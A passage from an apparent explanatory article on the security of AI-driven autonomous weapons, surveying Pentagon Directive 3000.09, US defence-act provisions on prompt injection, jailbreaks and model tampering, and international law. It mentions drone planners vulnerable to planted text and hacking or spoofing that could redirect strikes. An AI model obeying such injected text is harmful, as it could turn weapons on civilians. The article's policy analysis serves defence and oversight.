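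It helps to check a target against a second source that the attacker hasn't tampered with. The crew that diverted its bomb from a church in 1999 could see the ground, whereas headquarters had only coordinates. For drones, the second source might be a satellite picture, a nearby soldier or another aircraft with different software. An operator with 12 seconds per request won't have time to consult one. The check is most realistic for fixed targets, which will still be there a few minutes later.

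### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed of these rules. Its 2023 text lists cyberattack, jamming, spoofing and interference with suppliers among the causes of weapon failure. It requires tests against an enemy who adapts. It also requires anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures in proportion to the harm interference could do. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request instructions from its operator. These requirements cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

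Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The testing requirement's effectiveness depends on the people who carry it out, and the independent test office has lost most of its posts.

The directive is binding inside the Pentagon, but the Pentagon can rewrite it because it is internal policy. It doesn't require signed commands, encrypted storage or any other particular defence. The 2023 text applies until officials sign the update that the president ordered in June 2026. The dispute over definitions that Just Security describes matters because a weapon that officials classify as semi-autonomous can avoid the senior review.

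Section 1512 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon.

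Both sections require the Pentagon only to write rules. Contractors must follow the standards once they appear in their contracts. The act therefore doesn't forbid the Pentagon from fielding a drone whose planner is vulnerable to planted text, and how much protection it gives depends on how strict the policy and contracts are.

The closest thing to an international security rule is one of the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. It says that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy its wording by considering the risk and then accepting it.

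Some binding law applies indirectly. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and a weapon that hackers can easily redirect at civilians should have difficulty passing that review. But the article doesn't mention hacking, and the United States is not a party to the protocol. The European Union's AI Act contains cybersecurity requirements but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

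Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and the talks have not produced any security requirements for weapons now in use.

Even a binding agreement on these defences would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need to examine a drone's software to check whether it verifies its commands or encrypts its storage. Few armies will show that software to a rival who might use it to find vulnerabilities.
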